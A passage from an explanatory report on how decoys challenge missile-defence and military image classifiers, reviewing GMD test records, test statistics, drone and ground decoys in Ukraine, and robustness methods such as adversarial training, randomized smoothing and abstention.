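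In the main US system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), a computer on board the interceptor makes the final choice of target. The interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys its target by steering into it. According to the American Physical Society, the objects come into view of the kill vehicle's infrared sensor about a minute before impact. They look like points of light until the last few seconds, when it is too late to switch targets. The computer therefore has to pick out the warhead by comparing each point's brightness and flicker with stored data on the expected warhead.

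JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the public summary of a study that Congress requested, concluded that the US Missile Defense Agency was good at hitting test warheads, but often in conditions that did not challenge its ability to pick them out. Outside scientists had persuaded the agency in 2006 to take a more realistic view of decoys, but existing hardware and contracts slowed the change. JASON feared that the agency's plans would fall behind the threat, and wanted an independent body to design countermeasures and, where warranted, fly them against the defence. The Pentagon withheld 89 pages when it released the summary, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

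### Eighteen tests, 1999 to 2018

The Union of Concerned Scientists found that none of the first 18 GMD intercept tests used realistic decoys. The finding comes from *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019), which reviewed each test using Pentagon briefings, videos and other public records to work out what the kill vehicle would have seen.

| Tests | Objects accompanying the mock warhead | Result |
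|---|---|---|
| 1999 (one) | Balloon six times as bright as the warhead, rocket stage three times as bright | Hit |
| 2000 (two) | Same objects, but one balloon did not inflate properly | Both missed |
| 2001 (two) | Smaller balloon, probably over three times as bright, and rocket stage | Both hit |
| 2002 (two) | Large balloon, rocket stage and two small balloons a third to half as bright | Both hit |
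| 2002–2005 (three) | Interceptor failed before the final approach | All missed |
| 2006 and 2007 (two) | No decoys | One glancing blow, one hit |
| 2008 (one) | Balloons did not deploy | Hit |
| 2010–2013 (three) | Decoys planned, but the kill vehicle failed or did not separate | All missed |
| 2014 (one) | Apparently two decoys and the rocket stage | Hit |
| 2017 (one) | Apparently one dimmer decoy and a brighter rocket stage | Hit |

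Two earlier flights, in 1997 and 1998, observed a group of objects without trying to hit any of them. The sensor could not distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead, and the intercept tests did not include those.

A computer's success at telling a warhead from a much brighter object is almost no evidence that it can tell the warhead from a close match. Suppose brightness readings have a spread of about 20 per cent and are compared on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. An object three times as bright as the warhead is then separated from it by about 5.5 times the spread (ln 3 / 0.2). With a threshold halfway between the two, the computer would misclassify about three readings in a thousand. If a decoy were only 10 per cent brighter than the warhead, the separation would be about 0.5 times the spread, and the computer would be wrong 41 per cent of the time.

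The testers also gave the kill vehicle's computer a description of each object in advance. A television crew filmed Ronald Kadish, who then ran the missile defence programme, as he learned that the balloon had not deployed properly in the July 2000 test. "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," he said, calling this a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster, so the test did not show how much the faulty decoy would have mattered.

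The tests were easier than an attack in other ways too. In the 2017 test, the mock warhead spun steadily, which gave a constant signal, whereas a North Korean warhead would probably wobble or tumble. In a 2001 test, the rocket seems to have released its objects roughly along the kill vehicle's line of sight, which kept them all in the vehicle's narrow field of view.

Wright's organisation has long criticised the programme, but the Missile Defense Agency, in its own report on the 2014 test, also rated the discrimination task near the minimum level of difficulty. The agency made the decoys easy because it mainly wanted to show that a kill vehicle could hit a warhead at a closing speed of about seven kilometres per second, and a difficult decoy would have made a miss harder to interpret. The tests were a reasonable way to study collision, but people have since cited them as evidence that the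 system can tell warheads from decoys, which the tests barely measured.

### The tests since 2018

GMD has made at least two more intercept attempts, and both succeeded. In March 2019, it fired two interceptors at a single intercontinental-range target. According to the Missile Defense Agency, the first destroyed the mock warhead, and the second detected no other warhead, so it struck the most threatening object left among the debris. Before the flight, DOT&E had described it as the system's first operational test.

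In December 2023, an upgraded interceptor hit an intermediate-range target. The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked* notes that the target carried countermeasures. The agency did not disclose what they were, so they may have been more realistic than the earlier balloons, or no harder to recognise.

The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests from 1999 onwards. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) calls the December 2023 success the programme's 13th. Part of the difference probably comes from the glancing blow in 2006, which the agency counts as a success even though it did not destroy the warhead.

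The Society adds that, as of 2021, no GMD flight test had included complex countermeasures. The Pentagon uses that term for penetration aids combined with a moving target, such as a tumbling warhead. Only two of the 20 tests used targets of intercontinental range. In every successful test, the testers picked a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky.

DOT&E's assessment has hardly changed in this period. Its fiscal year 2019 report credited GMD with the ability to defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures", and its fiscal year 2025 report used the same phrase. The later report lists no live GMD intercept for 2025. In June 2025, a new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile, and GMD used the data to simulate an intercept.

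Other US systems have faced countermeasures in tests. DOT&E reports that the ship-based Aegis system picked out and hit a medium-range target that carried them. But it criticises testing across the whole programme, on land and at sea, for limited variety in countermeasures, debris and numbers of attacking missiles. It says the Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability rather than to resemble an attack.

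The tests of 2026 have not filled this gap. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) reports that the first milestone test of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, tried an autonomous directed-energy system against drones and cruise missiles in June. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first large-scale tests concentrated on software and the links between sensors and weapons. The next GMD interceptor had not reached its design review by August, after an 18-month delay over motor problems, according to Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026).

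### What can twenty tests prove?

Even with perfect decoys, 20 tests would be too few to show that a classifier is reliable. If a classifier has an error rate p and its trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials to make that chance no more than 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

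Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 trials without an error, or 93 trials if there is one error. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without an error. Wilkening's requirement that the system miss no more than about 2.2 per cent of warheads would take 135 trials without an error.

GMD has averaged 0.8 tests a year. At that pace, 59 tests would take about 74 years and 299 would take about 374 years. The American Physical Society estimates that a test costs $200 million to $300 million, so 59 would cost $12 billion to $18 billion.

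The test record so far is much smaller. The overall result of 11 hits in 20 is consistent with a true success rate of 32 to 77 per cent, but it is a poor measure of the classifier because the known misses came from hardware problems. The seven tests through 2018 in which decoys deployed and the kill vehicle hit the warhead are a better measure. The classifier chose correctly in all seven, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 35 per cent.

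Each of the seven tests included at least three objects, so a kill vehicle choosing at random would have had less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting the warhead every time. GMD can evidently tell a warhead from a much brighter or dimmer object when it is given advance information about what to look for.

More tests of the same sort would not strengthen the conclusion much. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions the tester cares about, but most of the successful tests with decoys used the same few balloons. After 299 trials without a failure, a tester could be confident that the defence can handle those balloons and still not know whether it can handle a decoy that an enemy designed to resemble the warhead.

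Simulation can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but every run uses the same assumptions about what the decoys look like, so more runs can't correct an error in those assumptions. DOT&E says that independent reviewers have accredited more of the agency's models than before, but that significant gaps remain. In fiscal year 2024, the agency stopped funding a simulation of the whole system, and DOT&E considers a full assessment impossible without one.

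The agency also has a reason not to make its tests harder. According to the American Physical Society, intercept tests are the most visible sign of what the system can do, and the agency regards them as a message to potential enemies. Engineers would learn more from a failure against a realistic decoy than from another success against a bright balloon, but the failure would make the system look weak to those enemies.

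### How hard is it to build a decoy that works?

There is only weak evidence that a defence can beat good decoys, but an enemy may not be able to build them. The best public case that this would be difficult is in the history by CSIS. By 1978, the United States had spent more than $1.9 billion ($9.4 billion in 2024 money) on its main programme for getting warheads past defences, which also developed manoeuvring warheads. Even chaff, a cloud of fine wires or strips that reflect radar, took almost a decade to develop, by one account.

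Expensive decoys could still be useless. The US Navy took nearly three years to produce a set for its Polaris missile. The decoys turned out to be too small for the low-frequency Soviet radars to see, and the chaff and jammers were set to the wrong frequencies. By 1969, the US Air Force had concluded that the least risky attack on a sophisticated defence was to send warheads and no decoys at all. (In the allocation game described earlier, that is also the best attack in some conditions.)

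The Soviet Union had mixed results too. In 1961, it flew inflatable decoys, a radar-reducing device and a jammer against its own experimental defence. Accounts of how well the countermeasures worked differ, and each favours its source. According to the defence's chief designer, his operators could tell the inflatable decoys apart, the radar-reducing device did not open, and a change in radar pulses defeated the jammer. According to the institute that built the countermeasures, a state commission thought highly of them after further flights in 1963.

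CSIS concludes that the main cost of a countermeasure is showing that it works. Attackers, like defenders, have only small samples to judge from. The defender can also update its software secretly, so a decoy that worked last year may no longer work.

This history is a less certain guide to what North Korea would do. American planners wanted high confidence against a Soviet defence they could not inspect. A country with a few missiles might accept much less, especially if it would lose little when a decoy failed. Some look-alikes also need no precise design. The American Physical Society notes that North Korea has shown it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which could surround a warhead with debris that looks similar on radar. US intelligence judged in 1999 that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell countermeasure technology.

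The Society's study concludes that for the next 15 years GMD can't be expected to reliably defend against more than the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles. The Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the study's first edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

CSIS and the Society disagree less about the facts than they appear to, because CSIS focuses on the attacker's uncertainty about whether decoys would work and the Society on the defender's. The public evidence suggests that both would be uncertain. The attacker's doubts help deterrence, because a government unsure of its missiles may decide not to fire. Those doubts no longer protect anyone once the missiles are in the air, and it would be unwise to rely on a defence that has never faced a realistic decoy.

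### Missiles in combat

The clearest combat example of a look-alike beating a missile defence was accidental. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere. JASON describes the resulting debris and the missiles' wobbling flight as inadvertent but effective countermeasures against the Patriot system of that era.

On the other side, CSIS cites newer evidence that US-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures. It lists the short-range Iskander among the missiles thought to carry them. The New York Times reported in March 2022 that Iskanders had released dart-shaped decoys about a foot long, which an American intelligence official said were meant to mislead radars and heat-seeking interceptors.

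These intercepts show that the countermeasures don't always work, but CSIS gives no figures for how many such missiles Russia fired, how many released decoys or how many got through. An intercept could mean that the classifier recognised the decoys, that the decoys failed to deploy, or that the defenders had enough interceptors to shoot at everything. DOT&E can't settle the question either, because it has no access to the US Army's data on how Patriot performed in Ukraine.

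We could also infer little about GMD from Patriot's success. Patriot intercepts missiles near the end of their flight, inside the atmosphere, where air has already slowed the lightest decoys. JASON left Patriot out of its 2010 study partly because telling warheads from other objects matters less in that phase.

The evidence from Iran is somewhat closer to the midcourse problem. US Aegis destroyers, which have an interceptor designed to hit missiles in space, engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, the ground-based THAAD system helped to defend Israel, and DOT&E reported that Patriot "showed some capability" against a salvo aimed at a US air base in Qatar. DOT&E's public report doesn't include hit rates or the number of missiles that carried decoys. The Missile Defense Agency has analysed how its systems performed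 in real attacks, and DOT&E calls that work highly valuable, but the results are not public.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that such successes are not evidence that a defence against intercontinental missiles would work. This goes too far if it means that nothing can be learned from combat, which does test radars, crews and interceptors under pressure. But the argument holds for decoys, because nobody outside the military can tell whether the classification was difficult.

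These wars used up interceptors quickly. CNN reported in July 2025 that the United States had fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors in the twelve-day war, about a quarter of its stock. There is no public count of how many were fired at decoys or debris.

### Decoy drones

Russia has used decoys on a far larger scale in its drone attacks on Ukraine, mixing armed drones with cheap unarmed ones that look similar on radar. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine and as many as 75 per cent of the new drones leaving a major Russian factory. These figures are estimates from a person familiar with production and a Ukrainian electronics specialist.

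Decoy drones don't need to fool a defence for long. Suppose, for illustration, that a decoy costs a fifth as much as an armed drone. An attacker could then send 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, or spend the same money on 60 armed drones. If the defence can't tell them apart and every interceptor destroys whatever it is fired at, the average number of armed drones that get through is:

| Interceptors | 50 armed drones and 50 decoys | 60 armed drones |
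|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 50 |
| 30 | 35 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 |

The decoys help the attacker only if the defence has more than 20 interceptors. Otherwise, the attacker does better to spend the money on warheads, as in the missile examples.

Decoys also make published interception rates hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of 100 drones were decoys and the defenders shot down 80. If the other 20 were decoys that the defenders recognised and ignored, no armed drone got through. If the defenders shot down all 50 decoys and only 30 armed drones, 40 per cent of the armed drones got through. The interception rate is 80 per cent in both cases. To measure how well the decoys worked, an analyst would need to know what each drone was carrying and what the defenders fired at it.

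The cost of the interceptor matters as much as the classifier's error rate. A Patriot interceptor costs several million dollars and a decoy drone perhaps $10,000, so a single false positive can cost the defenders hundreds of times what the attacker spent. If the defenders can shoot down the decoy with a machine gun, the same false positive costs them little.

Ukraine has used airborne decoys too. In May 2023, photographs from the Luhansk region showed the wreckage of an American ADM-160, a small air-launched missile that imitates the radar signature of an aircraft. The wreckage proves that the decoy was launched, but not that a Russian radar crew mistook it for an aircraft or fired at it.

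### Wooden launchers, dummy soldiers and striped trucks

For ground decoys, the closest thing to a measured effect comes from Ukraine's wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Russia had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at these copies within a few weeks. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making the decoys look successful. It also doesn't show how many copies the Russians saw and ignored, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

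People probably made most of those mistakes, because Russian drones spotted the launchers and soldiers watching the video decided what to strike. A decoy can therefore fool a person watching video, but a learned classifier may depend on different features and could do better or worse on the same picture.

Governments disclose little about where they already use such classifiers. US government auditors, whom Wright quotes, described GMD's software in 2002 as comparing each object's signal with reference data on how the expected objects should look, which doesn't require machine learning. DOT&E mentions an upgrade called "Advanced Object Classification" for an early-warning radar in Alaska but doesn't describe its method. NDTV Profit reports that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, said the system in the June 2026 Golden Dome test had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" its targets,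 but a system can do all of that with hand-written rules. Some attack drones in Ukraine do use machine vision, often to stay on a target after jamming cuts the radio link to the operator who chose it.

Soldiers now have reason to fool software as well as people. Russian trucks with striped paint appeared in 2026, and dummy soldiers have also been seen at the front. Bold stripes might break up the outline that a classifier associates with a truck. They might also make the truck easier for a human operator to see, or stop working once engineers add pictures of striped trucks to the training data. A Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty report gives expert judgement on these questions but no measurements. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks discusses how decoys could mislead classifiers, but its author sells decoys and presents the effect as his own proposal, not something he has observed.

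Measuring the effect of the paint would be fairly cheap. A tester could fly the same recognition software past striped and plain trucks at matching distances and angles, and count how often it failed to recognise each kind. If the stripes cut the recognition rate from 80 to 60 per cent, about 80 independent sightings of each kind of truck would usually be enough to detect the difference. Unlike in an interceptor test, the same trucks could be ready for another pass within minutes.

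## Can training or mathematical guarantees make the classifier robust?

Engineers have two main ways to make a learned classifier resist small, deliberate changes to its input. In adversarial training, the network learns from examples that software has altered to fool it. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of each input, so engineers can prove that small changes won't alter the answer. Both methods need a stated limit on how much the attacker can change, so they are a poor fit for decoys.

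### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training reduces a network's average loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct ones. Adversarial training first lets an attacker change every training input x by some amount δ within a limit ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L is the loss, y is the correct class and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum finds the allowed change to each input that produces the highest loss. The outer minimum trains the network to classify the changed inputs correctly.

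Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so software approximates it with a short search. Each step works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, moves every pixel slightly in that direction and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, say researchers commonly use ten steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Training their best network to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes took hundreds of millions of computer-generated pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

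Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The leaderboard tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, its newest networks dated from 2024, and the best results were:

| Image test | Largest change to each pixel | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same network | Ordinary accuracy of the best undefended network |
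|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training clearly helps, since an undefended network would get almost none of the attacked pictures right. But an attacker who may change each pixel by about 3 per cent of the brightness range can still make the best CIFAR-10 network misclassify a quarter of the pictures. Wilkening's missile defence could tolerate misclassifying only about 2 per cent of warheads.

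The robust network is also less accurate when nobody attacks it. On CIFAR-10, it misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary pictures, about 13 times as many as the best undefended network. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the robust networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

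Whether the robust network is the better choice depends on how often attacks occur. If every attack fools the undefended network and all errors are equally harmful, the robust network makes fewer errors once attacks exceed about 7 per cent of inputs on CIFAR-10, or about 16 per cent on ImageNet. By this measure, a car that meets one doctored sign in a million should use the undefended network, while the robust one suits a weapon whose targets are all trying to hide.

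More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated the trend. They estimate that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent, and that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Some of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. Their best network got 2,629 attacked pictures wrong, and they judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Leaving those pictures out raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. The judges were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4, so the exact share is uncertain, but the finding fits the earlier evidence that a small change in pixels can change what a picture shows.

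### A guarantee from noise

A network that survives AutoAttack may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee that covers every attack within a limit. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. Suppose there are two classes and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the majority answer. Then no change to the input with a total size below

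R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99 per cent, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the input. If 99 per cent of the copies are on the correct side, that surface is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. An attacker must therefore move the input at least 2.33σ to split the vote evenly. The proof makes no assumptions about how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size.

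Size here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 covers changing 100 values by about 30 brightness steps out of 255 each, or changing every value in a typical ImageNet picture by less than one step. Changing every value by the 4 steps that the ImageNet leaderboard allows would give a distance of about 6.1, more than five times the radius.

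The noise also makes pictures harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues classified 57 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and could certify the correct answer out to a radius of 1.0 for 37 per cent. Later methods have improved these figures, but adding more noise still increases the largest radius that can be certified and lowers ordinary accuracy.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If the network classifies 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a photo of an inflatable tank as "tank", the system will certify "tank" with a radius of 1.16. The certificate then guarantees only that changes to the photo smaller than that radius won't correct the mistake.

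### How many copies fit before the deadline?

The system has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies and, to be safe, use a value near the low end of what the sample allows. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is only 0.001 to the power 1/n. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.16 therefore takes about 690 copies that all agree. If 1 per cent disagree, the certified radius approaches 1.16 as the number of copies grows but stays below it.

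Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify 100 copies of an ImageNet picture on one graphics card, and 110 seconds to certify a picture with 100,000. The other times below assume that time grows in proportion to the number of copies, and the radii follow from the formula with σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies | Time | Certified radius if all agree | Certified radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
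| 100 | 0.15 s | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 s | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 11 s | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 110 s | 1.9 | 1.1 |

A car at 120 km/h travels 5 metres while the system classifies 100 copies, and 3.7 kilometres while it classifies 100,000. A missile interceptor whose sensor has the objects in view for about a minute couldn't classify 100,000 copies of even one picture in that time. Newer hardware helps less than one might expect. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports about 200 seconds for 50,000 copies of an ImageNet picture on a newer card, and 5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture. Several processors could share the copies, but a small drone has little room or power for extra processors.

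A system that needs only an answer, without a radius, can use fewer copies, but it gives no answer when the vote is too close. In a test with σ = 0.25, the system gave no answer for 12 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures when it used 100 copies, 4 per cent when it used 1,000 and 1 per cent when it used 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could bring the vote close to even so that the system often fails to answer.

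In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) says the main weakness of randomized smoothing is the time it takes, and proposes to stop sampling as soon as the evidence is good enough. If the first ten of 100,000 noisy copies already show that the system can't certify an input, it can skip the rest. As with Wald's sequential test, though, an attacker can cancel the saving by deliberately producing close cases.

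*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a second network to predict the result of the vote from one pass over the original picture. That pass replaces up to 10,000 noisy copies per picture, and the certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of the usual method's. But the guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the pictures used to calibrate it. An attacker who chooses an input because the second network is overconfident about it breaks that assumption, so the guarantee is weakest against the deliberate attacks it is meant to cover.

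*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification, using a straight-line approximation of the network near each input. Even a tenfold speedup would only cut 110 seconds to 11. The paper also reports certifying 81 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at one radius, compared with 29 per cent for an older method. An improvement that large needs an independent check, particularly of how the approximation affects the guarantee.

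### Attacks outside the limit

A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may have little resistance to large changes to a few. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked such networks by changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture. Against the strongest attacks, one of these networks classified fewer than 10 per cent of pictures correctly. A network trained against changes to a few pixels classified 32 to 35 per cent correctly. The defence therefore depends on guessing what kind of change the attacker will make. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues from tests of ten leaderboard networks that using a single measure of distance can hide a network's worst failures.

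Attackers in the field rarely work within any limit on pixel changes. A metal reflector beside a tank may add a few very bright spots to a radar picture, and a printed patch replaces everything behind it. Such a limit can therefore exclude changes that a cheap object easily causes. Lemeire and colleagues add that limiting pixel changes doesn't ensure that they obey the physics of radar imaging, so the limit can also include changes that no object could cause.

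Decoys raise the deeper problem of invariance described earlier. If a decoy's picture lies within ε of a real tank's, adversarial training teaches the network to classify the decoy as a threat. If it lies further away, the training has no direct effect on how the network classifies it. Adding the decoy to the training data with the label "harmless" doesn't always solve this. If the two pictures are less than 2ε apart, some pictures lie within ε of both, and the network would have to classify each of those as both a threat and harmless.

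Randomized smoothing has the same difficulty. If a picture of a real tank has a certified radius of 1.16, every decoy whose picture lies within that distance is certain to be classified as a tank too. A larger radius therefore improves protection against disguised threats but weakens it against close decoys.

### Training on known decoys

An engineer who has examples of the attacker's decoys can label them harmless and train the classifier on them. This works if the sensors record some difference between the decoys and the real threats, and if later decoys show the same difference. The second condition is harder to meet because the attacker can change the design.

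Suppose a sensor measures brightness and wobble, with independent bell-curve noise in each. The known decoys differ from warheads by 3 standard deviations in brightness and 1.5 in wobble. The best classifier for these decoys gives brightness twice the weight of wobble and achieves a separation of about 3.4. The attacker then builds decoys with the right brightness but the old wobble. With leakage held at 10 per cent, the false-alarm rates are:

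| Classifier | Decoys | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old decoys | Old | 2% |
| Trained on the old decoys | New | 73% |
| Retrained on the new decoys | New | 41% |

The attacker has made the decoys better, so even the retrained classifier does much worse than before. The old classifier does even worse because it relies mostly on a difference between decoys and warheads that no longer exists. Leakage doesn't change, so tests with real warheads would not reveal the decline.

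Training on many kinds of decoy should reduce this reliance on one flaw, but there is little public evidence on how well it works for real weapons. The US missile tests did not measure this, because the testers described the balloons to the interceptor's computer in advance. Targets can also change after training. In Ukraine, crews can repaint their striped trucks once engineers have trained a classifier on the stripes.

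To estimate how a classifier will perform on new decoys, a tester should keep whole types of decoy out of the training data. Many researchers instead split a collection of pictures at random, which puts different pictures of the same decoy in both the training and test sets, so the test measures how well the classifier recognises familiar decoys. The number of types matters more than the number of pictures. By the formula used earlier for missile tests, a classifier would have to handle 59 unfamiliar types without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that it handles at least 95 per cent of new types. The 59 types would also have to resemble the decoys the enemy will build.

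### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A defence's measured robust accuracy can only fall as attacks improve. Tests should therefore include adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. An enemy may get that knowledge from a leak or a captured drone, or may develop an attack without it by using a substitute network.

Defensive distillation is a well-known defence that failed such a test. Its inventors reported in 2016 that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The method trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, which makes the second network's final answers extremely confident. Existing attacks measured how the output responded to tiny changes in each pixel, and these responses had become so small that the computer often rounded them to zero. The attacks stalled, but pictures that the network would misclassify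 still existed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used the network's raw scores, which still responded to changes in the pixels, and their attacks succeeded every time.

Adversarial training can fail in a similar way if the training attack is too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a CIFAR-10 network trained on a one-step attack. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.6 per cent. With a limit of 8/255, ordinary accuracy was still 84.9 per cent but robust accuracy was zero. A network can learn to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust, so a tester who used only that attack might report success. Better training avoided the collapse, but measured robustness still depended on the attack used for testing. One network scored 51.3 per cent against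 a 50-step attack and 42.4 per cent against AutoAttack.

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, so it is a strong minimum test but does not adapt to a new defence. RobustBench partly compensates by accepting only kinds of network that can't simply block those attacks.

A tester can also check whether a claim is plausible before designing any attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) examined 14 published methods for detecting attacked inputs and proved that 12 of the claims, if true, would make it possible to build a classifier far more robust than any known, though too slow to use. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later tests completely broke many of the methods.

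The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on these problems through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. GARD's best-known public products are tools for testing defences, including Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and an expanded version of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. The programme also produced APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real settings, and training exercises from Google in which students try to break flawed defences. These resources make it easier to discover that a defence doesn't work, but GARD did not produce a general defence against look-alike inputs.

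DARPA's successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests AI in conditions closer to combat. It aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems, including ground vehicles and aircraft, with physical, electronic and cyber methods as well as adversarial inputs. DARPA's public description covers the aims and planned exercises but gives no error rates for any system.

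## Can the classifier decline to decide?

The best robust network for CIFAR-10 still misclassifies a quarter of attacked pictures, so a designer might prefer no answer to one that is probably wrong. Engineers call a refusal to classify an input an abstention, or rejection. Abstaining allows another look, a better sensor or a human check, but someone must still decide what happens to the object if none of these identifies it in time.

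### Chow's rule

A classifier should abstain whenever its best guess has a higher expected loss than abstaining. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines for recognising written characters. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for an abstention. The expected loss of the best guess is then 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, so the classifier should abstain when that probability is below 1 − c, the form of the rule given in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025). With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so there is no reason to abstain if c is one half or more, as Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) point out in *ATRO*.

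The two errors rarely cost the same in a defence. Let q be the probability that an object is a threat, and let C_A be the cost of abstaining. As in the cost-ratio rule, acting costs C_FP × (1 − q) on average and holding back costs C_FN × q. Abstaining is cheaper than both when

C_A / C_FN < q < 1 − C_A / C_FP.

If a missed threat is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, and an abstention is half as harmful as a false alarm, the system should abstain when q, the probability that the object is a threat, is between about 0.5 and 50 per cent. Without the option to abstain, it would fire whenever q was above 1 per cent, which covers nearly all of that range.

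Some designers set a target for coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier must answer, instead of a penalty for abstaining. *AbstainGNN* (2026) describes both approaches and cites a theoretical analysis of their equivalence. But coverage measured in testing does not reliably predict coverage during an attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

### What better decoys do to the undecided band

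Suppose decoy and threat scores are normally distributed, with means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If threats and decoys are equally common and both errors are equally harmful, the best single threshold is 1.5, which misclassifies 6.7 per cent of each class. If the classifier instead abstains between 1 and 2, each error rate falls to 2.3 per cent, but 13.6 per cent of each class remain undecided. The classifier therefore gives up about two right answers for each error it avoids. By Chow's rule, this band is best if an abstention is about 18 per cent as harmful as an error.

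Now suppose the attacker improves the decoys while the classifier keeps the same band:

| Decoys' average score | Classified as harmless | Undecided | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as the defence expects | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 3, the same as threats | 2% | 14% | 84% |

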